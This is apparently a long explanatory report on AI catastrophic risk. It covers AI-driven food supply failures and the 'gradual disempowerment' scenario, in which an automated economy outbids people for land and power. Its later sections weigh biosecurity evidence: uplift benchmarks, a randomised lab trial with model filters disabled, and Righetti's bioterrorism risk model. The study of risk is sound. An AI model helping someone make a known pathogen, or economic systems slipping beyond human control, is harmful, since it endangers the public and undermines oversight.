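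Past computer failures in the food industry have been much smaller. In 2021, criminals disabled computers at JBS, the world's largest meat processor, and the company was running normally again within about a week. A similar attack that year hit NEW Cooperative, an American supplier of feed grain for 11 million farm animals. Neither attack caused hunger, but both show that disabling one company's computers can affect a large part of the food supply.

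About 475 million of the world's 570 million farms are small, and many have little or no internet access. Critics of agricultural AI usually consider this unjust because small farmers will miss the benefits. It also means that a software failure would not affect a large share of food production, at least until those farmers adopt the same tools.

Farms' dependence on electricity, fuel and fertiliser is a more basic weakness, because it exists whether or not they use AI. Jehn summarises a study in which losing fertiliser, pesticides and similar supplies after a nuclear war cuts food production by up to 70 per cent, partly in addition to the losses from cold. An AI system that disrupted power grids or factories might cause some of the same shortages without any soot. But engineers could start repairs at once, because a software failure, unlike nuclear bombs, would leave the buildings, machines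 and workers in place.

The danger therefore depends mostly on how long the failure lasts compared with how long food supplies hold out. The British power cut of 2019 ended within an hour. World food stores would last about nine months, according to research that Jehn cites, so a global famine would require an outage that lasted months or ruined a planting season. But stores vary widely from place to place, and a poor city that imports its grain could run short within weeks. Governments could worsen the shortage by banning exports, as they did in 2007–08. A moderate failure could therefore cause a serious regional famine while the world as a whole still had enough food.

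The remedies are fairly ordinary. Developers can test new farm software on a few closely watched sites before selling it widely, and farmers can keep equipment they know how to run by hand. Buying from several suppliers and planting several varieties makes a shared error less likely. Governments can hold larger grain reserves and agree in advance not to ban exports. Most of this would also help after a drought or a volcanic eruption, so it is worth doing even if the AI risk turns out to be small.

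### A machine economy that outbids people

No machine has to break down in the last kind of famine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the economic explanation that Critch's Production Web story lacks. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people. Companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't.
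2. Wages, which now make up about 60 per cent of American national income, shrink towards nothing. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, most people can buy less and less.
3. Companies produce for whoever has money, which increasingly means other automated companies.
4. These companies need land, energy and raw materials, and bid up the prices.
5. Necessities become too expensive for most people, and the supply chains that provide them fall into disrepair because serving people no longer pays.

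Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this from disempowerment that leaves people comfortable. That kind could come first and would be easy to overlook while the economy was growing fast.

For most of history, workers were plentiful and land was scarce, and economists have a model of what happens under those conditions. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI (2024)* describes how, before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew until an additional worker produced only enough to stay alive. Machines and new technology then made labour scarce instead, and wages rose as output increased twentyfold. AI could reverse this by making labour plentiful again, since anyone with enough chips could copy an AI worker, while land would remain scarce.

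A simple version of the model shows the size of the effect. Let output Y depend on technology A, land T and labour L, with invented exponents:

Y = A × T^0.2 × L^0.8

Suppose AI workers that can replace people in any job increase the supply of labour a thousandfold. If land and technology stay the same, wages fall to a quarter of their old level and the rent on land rises about 250-fold. If technology also improves fourfold, wages return to their old level, but land costs about 1,000 times as much as it did originally. A worker who owned no land could then buy as many machine-made goods as before but might be unable to afford food.

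This supports the direction of the argument, but the fixed limit on land is an assumption of the model. Whether machines would really run short of land depends on how much they would need and how much is available.

### How much land would machines need?

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. One hectare of a large solar farm in a reasonably sunny place produces about 1 gigawatt-hour a year. These are rounded figures, but they are good enough for an estimate. To generate all of today's electricity from solar panels would take

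31,000 TWh ÷ 0.001 TWh per hectare = 31 million hectares

or about 2 per cent of cropland, an area the size of Poland. If the yield per hectare were 0.7 or 1.5 gigawatt-hours instead, the share would be 2.8 or 1.3 per cent.

Solar panels on every hectare of cropland would therefore supply about 52 times today's electricity. Hunger would become unavoidable before panels covered all the cropland, but probably not much before they covered half. In the nuclear war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot, crop production falls by up to half, and the survivors could still all eat if they shared food equally, wasted none at home and ate the crops now grown for animals. Electricity demand would have to grow about 26-fold for panels to cover half of the world's cropland.

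Growing 26-fold takes about 110 years at 3 per cent a year, but about 12 at 30 per cent. Starvation caused by solar panels therefore looks remote if the economy keeps growing at close to its present pace, but it can't be ruled out if machines can build more machines very quickly, as the most dramatic AI scenarios assume.

Even then, the panels would not have to be on farmland. The Sahara covers about 900 million hectares, enough in theory to generate 29 times today's electricity, and it gets more sun than most farmland. Machines could also use nuclear power or build at sea. Water is less of a separate problem than it seems, because a society with abundant electricity can remove the salt from seawater, though pumping the water to inland farms is expensive.

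Abundant electricity could also produce food. A hectare that yields 4 tonnes of wheat provides about 16 megawatt-hours of food energy, while the same hectare covered with solar panels provides 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. If factories could turn 5 per cent of that electricity into edible protein and fat, the panels would feed three times as many people as the wheat. Such factories exist only on a small scale, but a machine economy able to cover half the world's farmland with panels could presumably build more.

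Comparing prices favours the machines more than comparing quantities does. At an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour, the electricity from a hectare of panels sells for $40,000 a year. Four tonnes of wheat at an assumed $250 a tonne sell for $1,000. The panels are expensive, but just 5 per cent of their revenue would pay the landowner $2,000 in rent, twice what the whole crop sells for. So a solar company can already outbid many farmers. Most farmland is protected because nobody yet needs that much electricity, and because planning rules and the cost of connecting to the grid limit solar development.

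But outbidding a farmer for land wouldn't necessarily starve the farmer's customers, because they might be able to pay enough for food to cover the higher rent. Four tonnes of wheat contain enough calories to feed about 16 people for a year, so a rent of $2,000 comes to $125 per person. In the extreme case, where panels cost nothing and landowners collect the full $40,000, it comes to $2,500 per person. Many people in rich countries could pay that today, but someone living on $3 a day could not.

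Feeding all 8 billion people this way would take 500 million hectares, and at the extreme rent the land would cost $20 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of today's world output. If output had grown 26-fold along with electricity, the cost would be less than 1 per cent of output. The real cost could be several times larger, because electricity prices might rise if land became scarce and people need more than wheat. Still, an economy large enough to use half the world's farmland would probably be rich enough to feed everyone for a small part of its income. Starvation would then mean that whoever controlled the income had chosen not to pay for the food, or that people could no longer make them pay.

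### What else would have to go wrong

The claim therefore needs several assumptions that have little to do with land area:

- *Property.* People, their companies and their governments own almost all farmland now. Machines would have to buy it, which would make the sellers rich, or take it. People who own no land and receive no share of the proceeds would suffer first.
- *Prices.* Food would have to become more expensive faster than every source of human income grew, including rents, dividends, pensions and state benefits, and nobody could have found a cheaper way to make it.
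- *States.* Governments already subsidise farmers, limit what people may build on fields and ration food in wartime. They would have to stop doing so. They would also have to leave land rents untaxed, although a tax on land is unusually easy to justify, because it does not reduce the amount of land.
- *Resistance.* Hungry people vote, strike, riot and occupy fields. Someone or something would have to defeat them, or keep them too divided to act.

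Kulveit and colleagues answer that all of these protections depend on the economy and the state needing people. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even brutal regimes tended to collapse if they could not meet their people's basic needs. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on machines for its police and army would have much less to fear from its people. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them grow wealthier still. By the time people tried to use politics to protect their income, they might already have lost much of their political influence.

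This is a serious answer, and it moves the argument from resources to power, so the arithmetic cannot settle it. The evidence is mixed. States that live largely on oil revenue resemble the feared future in that they depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Norway uses the money to support its people generously, while Equatorial Guinea has left many of its citizens poor. Most rich countries also support pensioners and disabled people who produce little that anyone can sell. But these people can vote and have working relatives, and even an oil state needs human soldiers. No country has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people, so nobody has observed the condition the argument depends on.

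Defenders also have to explain why none of the new wealth reaches the hungry. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of farmland lost to solar panels, the robots join the workforce with pledges to give their earnings to charity. A few years later most of humanity starves, and Critch and Tsimerman do not say what became of the pledges. This is a large gap, because it would cost such an economy little to buy everyone food.

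Hunger on a smaller scale needs no such explanation. In 2020 between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished, although the world grew more than enough food for everyone. Markets and governments already let people with little money and little influence go hungry. If AI took away the wages of people in poor countries while its profits went to companies abroad, hunger there could become much worse long before machines took up any more farmland.

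## How is AI's help to biological misuse measured?

Engineered disease is the route to catastrophe that researchers have tested most directly. Because they cannot rehearse an attack, they give people harmless biology tasks and compare those who have an AI model with those who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference between the groups' results "uplift". It counts only help beyond what other tools provide, since a model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds little to an attacker's chances.

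The results seem to contradict one another. One of the best current models scores nearly three times as high as expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. But when 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, those with AI completed all the core tasks no more often than those without it.

### Questions, plans and laboratory work

Most tests of AI in biology are benchmarks, which are sets of difficult questions with known answers. They are quick to run, and researchers can put the same questions to every new model and to human experts. A benchmark measures how well a model answers clear questions, but not whether a beginner would think to ask them, notice a wrong answer or manage to follow a right one.

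In planning exercises, people spend hours or days working out on paper how they would carry out an attack, some with AI and some without, and experts score the plans. Comparing the scores can show whether AI helps with research and organisation. But nobody carries out the plans, so the scores depend on the experts' opinions about what would work.

In a randomised laboratory trial, people do real lab work with harmless materials. Researchers randomly assign them to work with or without AI, so any difference in talent or experience between the groups is due to chance. Assessors then judge the results without knowing who had AI. Such a trial includes the misread instructions and clumsy mistakes that a written test leaves out. It is also slow, so newer models have usually overtaken the ones tested by the time the results appear.

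Until early 2025, companies could often rely on benchmarks alone. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, companies used low scores to help rule out serious risk, because a model that knew less than experts was unlikely to replace one. This stopped working when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a high score does not prove that a model poses a serious risk, because the model can know more than an expert and still be of little use to a beginner.

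### The first comparisons

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early studies. In one from 2023, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But they had no comparison group that used only the internet, so they could not tell how much the students would have learned from an ordinary search.

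The next studies added a comparison with people who used only the internet. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and AI, and randomly assigned them in groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts did not score the AI groups' plans significantly higher. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half with doctorates in biology and half undergraduates, and also found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for anyone to judge the result.

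Peppin and colleagues, whose lead author worked at the AI company Cohere, concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk, but the evidence for this was weaker than it sounds. Even when an effect is real, a small study can easily fail to find a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. The RAND study had 45 participants, but they worked in groups, so there were fewer than 45 plans to compare. Gryphon Scientific was a contractor on three of the four studies, so a flaw in its methods could have affected all three.

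Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how better information affects the later parts of a biological attack, and they asked for research on the whole chain of steps.

Newer models soon did better in planning exercises. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and that this contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The paper adds that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

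### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest published test of hands-on work is a trial that Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours.

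The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it, and they could not ask anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute, but not how much the filters would have blocked.

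There were five tasks. Three of them formed the core and together stood in for the work of making a virus. One core task mainly tested careful handling, one began with a design problem that participants solved on a computer, and one tested production. A warm-up and a measurement task completed the set. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded:

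| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Handling (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Design (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had registered the last row as their main outcome. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is

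(4/77) ÷ (5/76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. If just two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared slightly helpful.

The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Forecasters in a companion study, some of them subject experts, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence about a moderate one.

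The individual tasks give some signs that AI helped. The clearest is the handling task. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent limit for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded and 63 per cent of those without it, which was significant. People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately in this way. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, the chance of at least one falling below the 5 per cent limit would still be

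1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

so a single significant result among four is weak evidence.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability of at least some benefit. They did this analysis after the trial, so it counts for less than the outcome they had registered, but it uses far more of the data than that outcome, which relied on nine successes.

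They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. These results are not independent, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally passed the first four. They still suggest that AI helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even when they did not finish.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did no better on the handling task, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

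The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. The registered plan and blind assessment also made it harder for anyone to influence the result.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some people took the trial as confirmation that amateurs struggle to make biological weapons because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. The next generation of models could help novices much more if they failed because of bad advice, but only a little if they failed because they lacked practical skill.

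For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. The team, from RAND and the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, focused on the design task, where participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting lab work.

At first sight, the problem seemed to be at the bench. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task, 56 had requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. That is a success rate of 21 per cent among people who apparently knew what to do. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials, and the right ones were only some of them. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another 4 used a wrong method. Only 29 people took a workable design into the laboratory, and the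 12 successes came from among them:

12/29 ≈ 41%

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, at most 17 failed because of the bench work. The other 31 had designs that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice, which Hong and colleagues had also noticed. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right things. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

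If all 60 people had received a correct design and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group, or 32 per cent, would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the design right may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with correct designs, no more than 18 per cent of the AI group could have completed all three tasks, the main outcome, because only 18 per cent completed the production task.

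Wrong advice is a better explanation for why AI failed to help with the design task than for why the task was hard, since more than four fifths of the internet group, which had no AI, also failed. If a 2026 model answers an old question correctly, that shows only what advice a novice would now receive. Another trial would be needed to test whether the novice would follow it properly.

SecureBio researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak had already argued, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), that tacit knowledge is not a single barrier because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks alone. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They say that grouping these skills together makes the easy ones look as hard to acquire as the difficult ones. They also argue that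 the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. This claim is hard to check in public because the evidence could itself be dangerous.

The trial partly supports them. Specialists expected novices to find the handling task difficult because people normally learn such skills from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without one. The popularity of YouTube also suggests that people can pick up some tacit knowledge by watching. But only 9 of 153 people completed all three core tasks in 156 hours, even with a working laboratory provided. Jia and colleagues show that many people can learn laboratory work by citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American universities awarded in 2022, but those graduates had teachers, years of practice and colleagues to ask, so their success is little evidence of what a beginner could do alone.

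### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues' own study, also published in February 2026, found a much larger effect when novices only had to answer questions. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology and gave them problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background worked through many written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long computing task under just one of those two conditions. The models were from the same period as those in the laboratory trial.

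The headline result is that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Accuracy without AI was about 5 per cent, so the odds of a right answer were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives

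0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%

which is close to the figure of just over 17 per cent that Zhang and colleagues report. People with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12 and 27 per cent. That is still a large improvement, although people with AI got most of the answers wrong.

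Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems, novices averaged 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, while experts averaged 22 per cent. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. The novices therefore made some answers worse, perhaps because they did not know which model to believe; about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Novices using AI did beat the models alone on one broad set of very hard questions.

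On one long problem, AI did not help novices, who scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding information, and that part shrinks when people already have a good source.

The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and most of those answering written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. Most of the written results also come from only ten people. Zhang and colleagues report that 90 per cent of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but the figure is based on what participants mentioned about models from 2025, not on a direct test of the safeguards.

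### What current models score

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6 per cent. The score is for a version with its biological filters switched off, and excludes any questions the model refused to answer. The public uses a version with the filters on, so the score reflects what the model knows rather than how much it would help them.

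The scoring rule makes the gap between the model and the experts look wider. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Suppose that a question has five statements and that someone judges each correctly 74 per cent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is

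0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

while someone who is right about each statement 91 per cent of the time would score

0.91⁵ ≈ 62%

These round figures almost reproduce the scores of the experts and the model. By these figures, the model makes about a third as many mistakes as the experts, which is impressive, but it does not know three times as much. The rule also explains how novices without AI could score as low as 5 per cent, since guessing on five statements would give 3 per cent.

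GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on this test than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but lower on two other biology benchmarks. SecureBio saw no distinct jump. SecureBio also helped produce Zhang and colleagues' study and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, so much of the alarming evidence from 2026 comes from one organisation. Similarly, Gryphon Scientific had a part in most of the reassuring evidence from 2024.

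Companies publish their own tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes several of the card's newer experiments. In one, a model had to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, so it could not rely on remembering the answers. In another, the model ran several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation, including recovering from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on the simulation would be worrying.

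OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new biological threats. They found it weak at this. But they were instructed to imitate someone without specialist knowledge by using short, open-ended requests, so the result is less informative about what an expert could get from the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September makes a similar distinction between known and new weapons. Anthropic judges that its model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a new one, though it is somewhat unsure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the model's successor, released on 9 November as two versions of the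 same underlying model. The version for general use has strong biology safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to the other.

Some developers are trying to make benchmarks more like laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. Older benchmarks tend to use tidy images and charts that scientists have selected for publication, while someone working in a lab has to make sense of blurred pictures, failed experiments and conflicting results. A good score would still not show that a person could carry out the next step.

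### How a high score and a null trial can both be true

Practical work can hide a large gain in knowledge. Suppose that a project has two parts, finding the right plan and carrying it out, and that 40 per cent of people with the internet find the right plan, compared with 80 per cent of people with AI. In both groups, one person in ten who has the right plan manages to carry it out. These figures are invented. The success rates are

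0.4 × 0.1 = 4% and 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

AI has doubled the chance of success. But in a trial with 76 people in each group, about three would succeed without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily arise by luck. The trial would probably report no significant effect, while a benchmark that tested only the planning would show a large one. Both results would be correct. If the practical part were easy enough for nine people in ten, the same AI would raise the success rate from 36 to 72 per cent, and the trial would almost certainly detect the difference.

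This is one reason to test the parts of a task as well as the whole. It also means a model's effect can change while the model stays the same, for example if better equipment makes the practical part easier.

The two kinds of test also differ in who questions the AI. Specialists write benchmark questions precisely and supply the relevant details, whereas a novice may describe the problem badly, leave out what matters and fail to notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that this could explain why trained scientists have had more success with AI than the participants in their trial did. If so, we can learn little from the laboratory trial about how much AI would help someone with a biology degree.

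No comparable trial has tested that. In METR's account of the laboratory trial, one of the trial's senior authors warns that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Studying what experts can do with AI would also need closer oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge. Most of the evidence concerns beginners, who have the most to learn from AI but also face the most other obstacles.

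Nobody knows whether a laboratory trial overstates or understates the help a real attacker would get, even if that attacker is a beginner. An attacker might have more time than the trial's 156 hours, more practice with AI or help from more skilled friends. But the trial's participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or keep their work secret. Some of their tasks were simpler than an attacker's would be, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project.

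The results also go out of date quickly. A team of four had spent more than a year on the trial, and METR counted four new frontier models released while it was running. Money was less of an obstacle than time. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

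METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. If a trial then found that a model helped novices more than expected from its benchmark scores, the company could tighten the safeguards. This would work only for models that stay on a company's own computers, because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

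## What do the test results say about the chance of a biological attack?

Even a trial that found a large uplift would not show how likely an attack is, because that depends mostly on factors outside the laboratory. Almost any adult could drive a car into a crowd, but hardly anyone does. Someone who learned from an AI system how to make a dangerous virus would still have to want to kill people indiscriminately, pay for equipment and avoid the police. The virus would then have to spread faster than health authorities could contain it.

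Righetti (2025) tries to put numbers on these steps in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research non-profit GovAI. Righetti estimates how likely "lone wolves" are to start an epidemic on purpose. The study defines lone wolves as individuals or groups of up to five people who do not act under the direction of a state or a terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It does not cover states, larger groups, accidents or weapons that do not spread from person to person.

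### Six numbers

The calculation multiplies six quantities:

- **A** is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment.
- **L** is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- **O** is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and escaping detection.
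- **R** is the chance that such a person sets out to do it in a given year and spends at least a month on it.
- **E** is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.
- **D** is the number of deaths if it does.

The first five factors give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and multiplying that chance by D gives expected deaths per year. The public-health response affects both E and D, since quarantines and vaccines can stop an outbreak early or limit how many people it kills.

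The evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Righetti bases A mainly on American degree statistics and D on the record of natural epidemics. For L, the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. For O, he looked at cases such as the 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain biological weapons, 10 of which succeeded. He explains E only in outline because the details could help an attacker, so outsiders can't fully check it.

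R is the hardest to estimate, because no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. Righetti judges from past cases that about two people with science degrees might have tried to cause one over 30 years if they had thought it possible. He also considers the rate at which Americans plot to assassinate their president, which is about ten times higher per person. Public records may miss many cases. They include about one American case every three years involving a well-known toxin, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

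People also give up. Righetti estimates that of those who work at it for a month, about 32 per cent would still be trying after three months and 8 per cent after a year. He combined estimates like these with a survey of experts, and found that 63 per cent of the predicted successes among science graduates came from people who kept at it for at least a year. An AI system that helped only these patient few would not add many attackers, so to change the total much, it would have to make success possible within a few months, before most people lose interest.

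### From 0.15 to 1.0 per cent

Righetti then supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by 10 percentage points. It also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. The table gives his figures and those of 11 reviewers, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The figures apply if nobody adds safeguards.

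| | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

A chance of 0.15 per cent a year means an average of one epidemic about every 670 years, and 1.0 per cent means one every 100 years. The figure of 2,000 deaths a year is also an average. In nearly every year there would be no such deaths, and in a very rare year there might be millions.

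The intervals are so wide that the lowest plausible figure with AI equals the central figure without it. The 1.0 per cent is also not an estimate for any existing system. No published trial has found a rise of 10 percentage points, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no rise in the share of people who completed every core task.

The reviewers were six experts on biology or security and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They had all read a draft of the study, so their agreement with Righetti partly results from seeing his figures first. They still disagreed with one another, and in several cases one person's 90 per cent range did not overlap with another's. Their uncertainty also grew along the chain of steps, from a typical range covering a factor of about ten for the number of people in each group to one covering a factor of about a thousand for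 deaths.

### The calculation with round numbers

Anyone can roughly repeat the calculation using the study's summary table, which divides people into those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. Arrows in the table show what changes with AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
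| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The summary table labels O the wrong way round. It describes O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of the study uses it as the share who succeed, which is 65 per cent for PhDs and 26 per cent for the rest. The mistake is easy to miss because reading the label literally barely changes the estimated chance of an epidemic without AI. With AI, it raises the estimate from 1.4 to 2.4 per cent.

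For biology PhDs without the AI, the expected number of capable attackers per year is

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 ≈ 0.0060

The same sum gives 0.0020 for science graduates and 0.0007 for everyone else, or 0.0087 in total. The study puts E at 20 per cent, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is

0.0087 × 0.20 ≈ 0.17%

With AI, the three groups contribute 0.012, 0.044 and 0.013, and the chance becomes

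0.069 × 0.20 ≈ 1.4%

Without the AI, PhDs account for about 70 per cent of the danger, even though science graduates outnumber them by more than 130 to one. With the AI, science graduates account for 63 per cent. Tests of how much AI helps novices matter so much to the result because a small rise in the success rate of a very large group can outweigh the experts' entire contribution to the danger.

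The calculated probabilities are fairly close to the published 0.15 and 1.0 per cent, but the calculated deaths are more than twice the published figures. Using the summary table's value of 2.5 million for D gives about 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it.

The difference arises because the study's results are medians, while 2.5 million is closer to a mean. Righetti had a computer draw a random value for each quantity from its range, multiply the values together, and repeat this 100,000 times. The published result is the median, or middle, product. When a few outcomes are enormous, the median can be far below the mean. If nine epidemics in ten killed 100,000 people and the tenth killed 10 million, the mean would be 1.09 million deaths, but the median would be only 100,000.

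The range for D runs from 0.1 million to 10 million. Righetti mostly uses distributions that are symmetrical on a scale of multiples, where doubling a value and halving it are equal steps. The middle of such a distribution is

√(0.1 million × 10 million) = 1 million

and its mean is about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the table. Using 1 million instead gives about 1,700 deaths a year without AI and 13,800 with it, which nearly matches the published 2,000 and 14,000. The smaller gap in the probabilities has a similar cause, since some of the table's other central values also lie above the middle of their ranges.

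A government that wants to compare the danger with other causes of death needs the mean number of deaths. With intervals as wide as the published ones, the mean would be about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The headline figures therefore understate the average loss that the study's assumptions imply, mostly because they give little weight to the small chance of a very large epidemic.

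### Which assumption matters most

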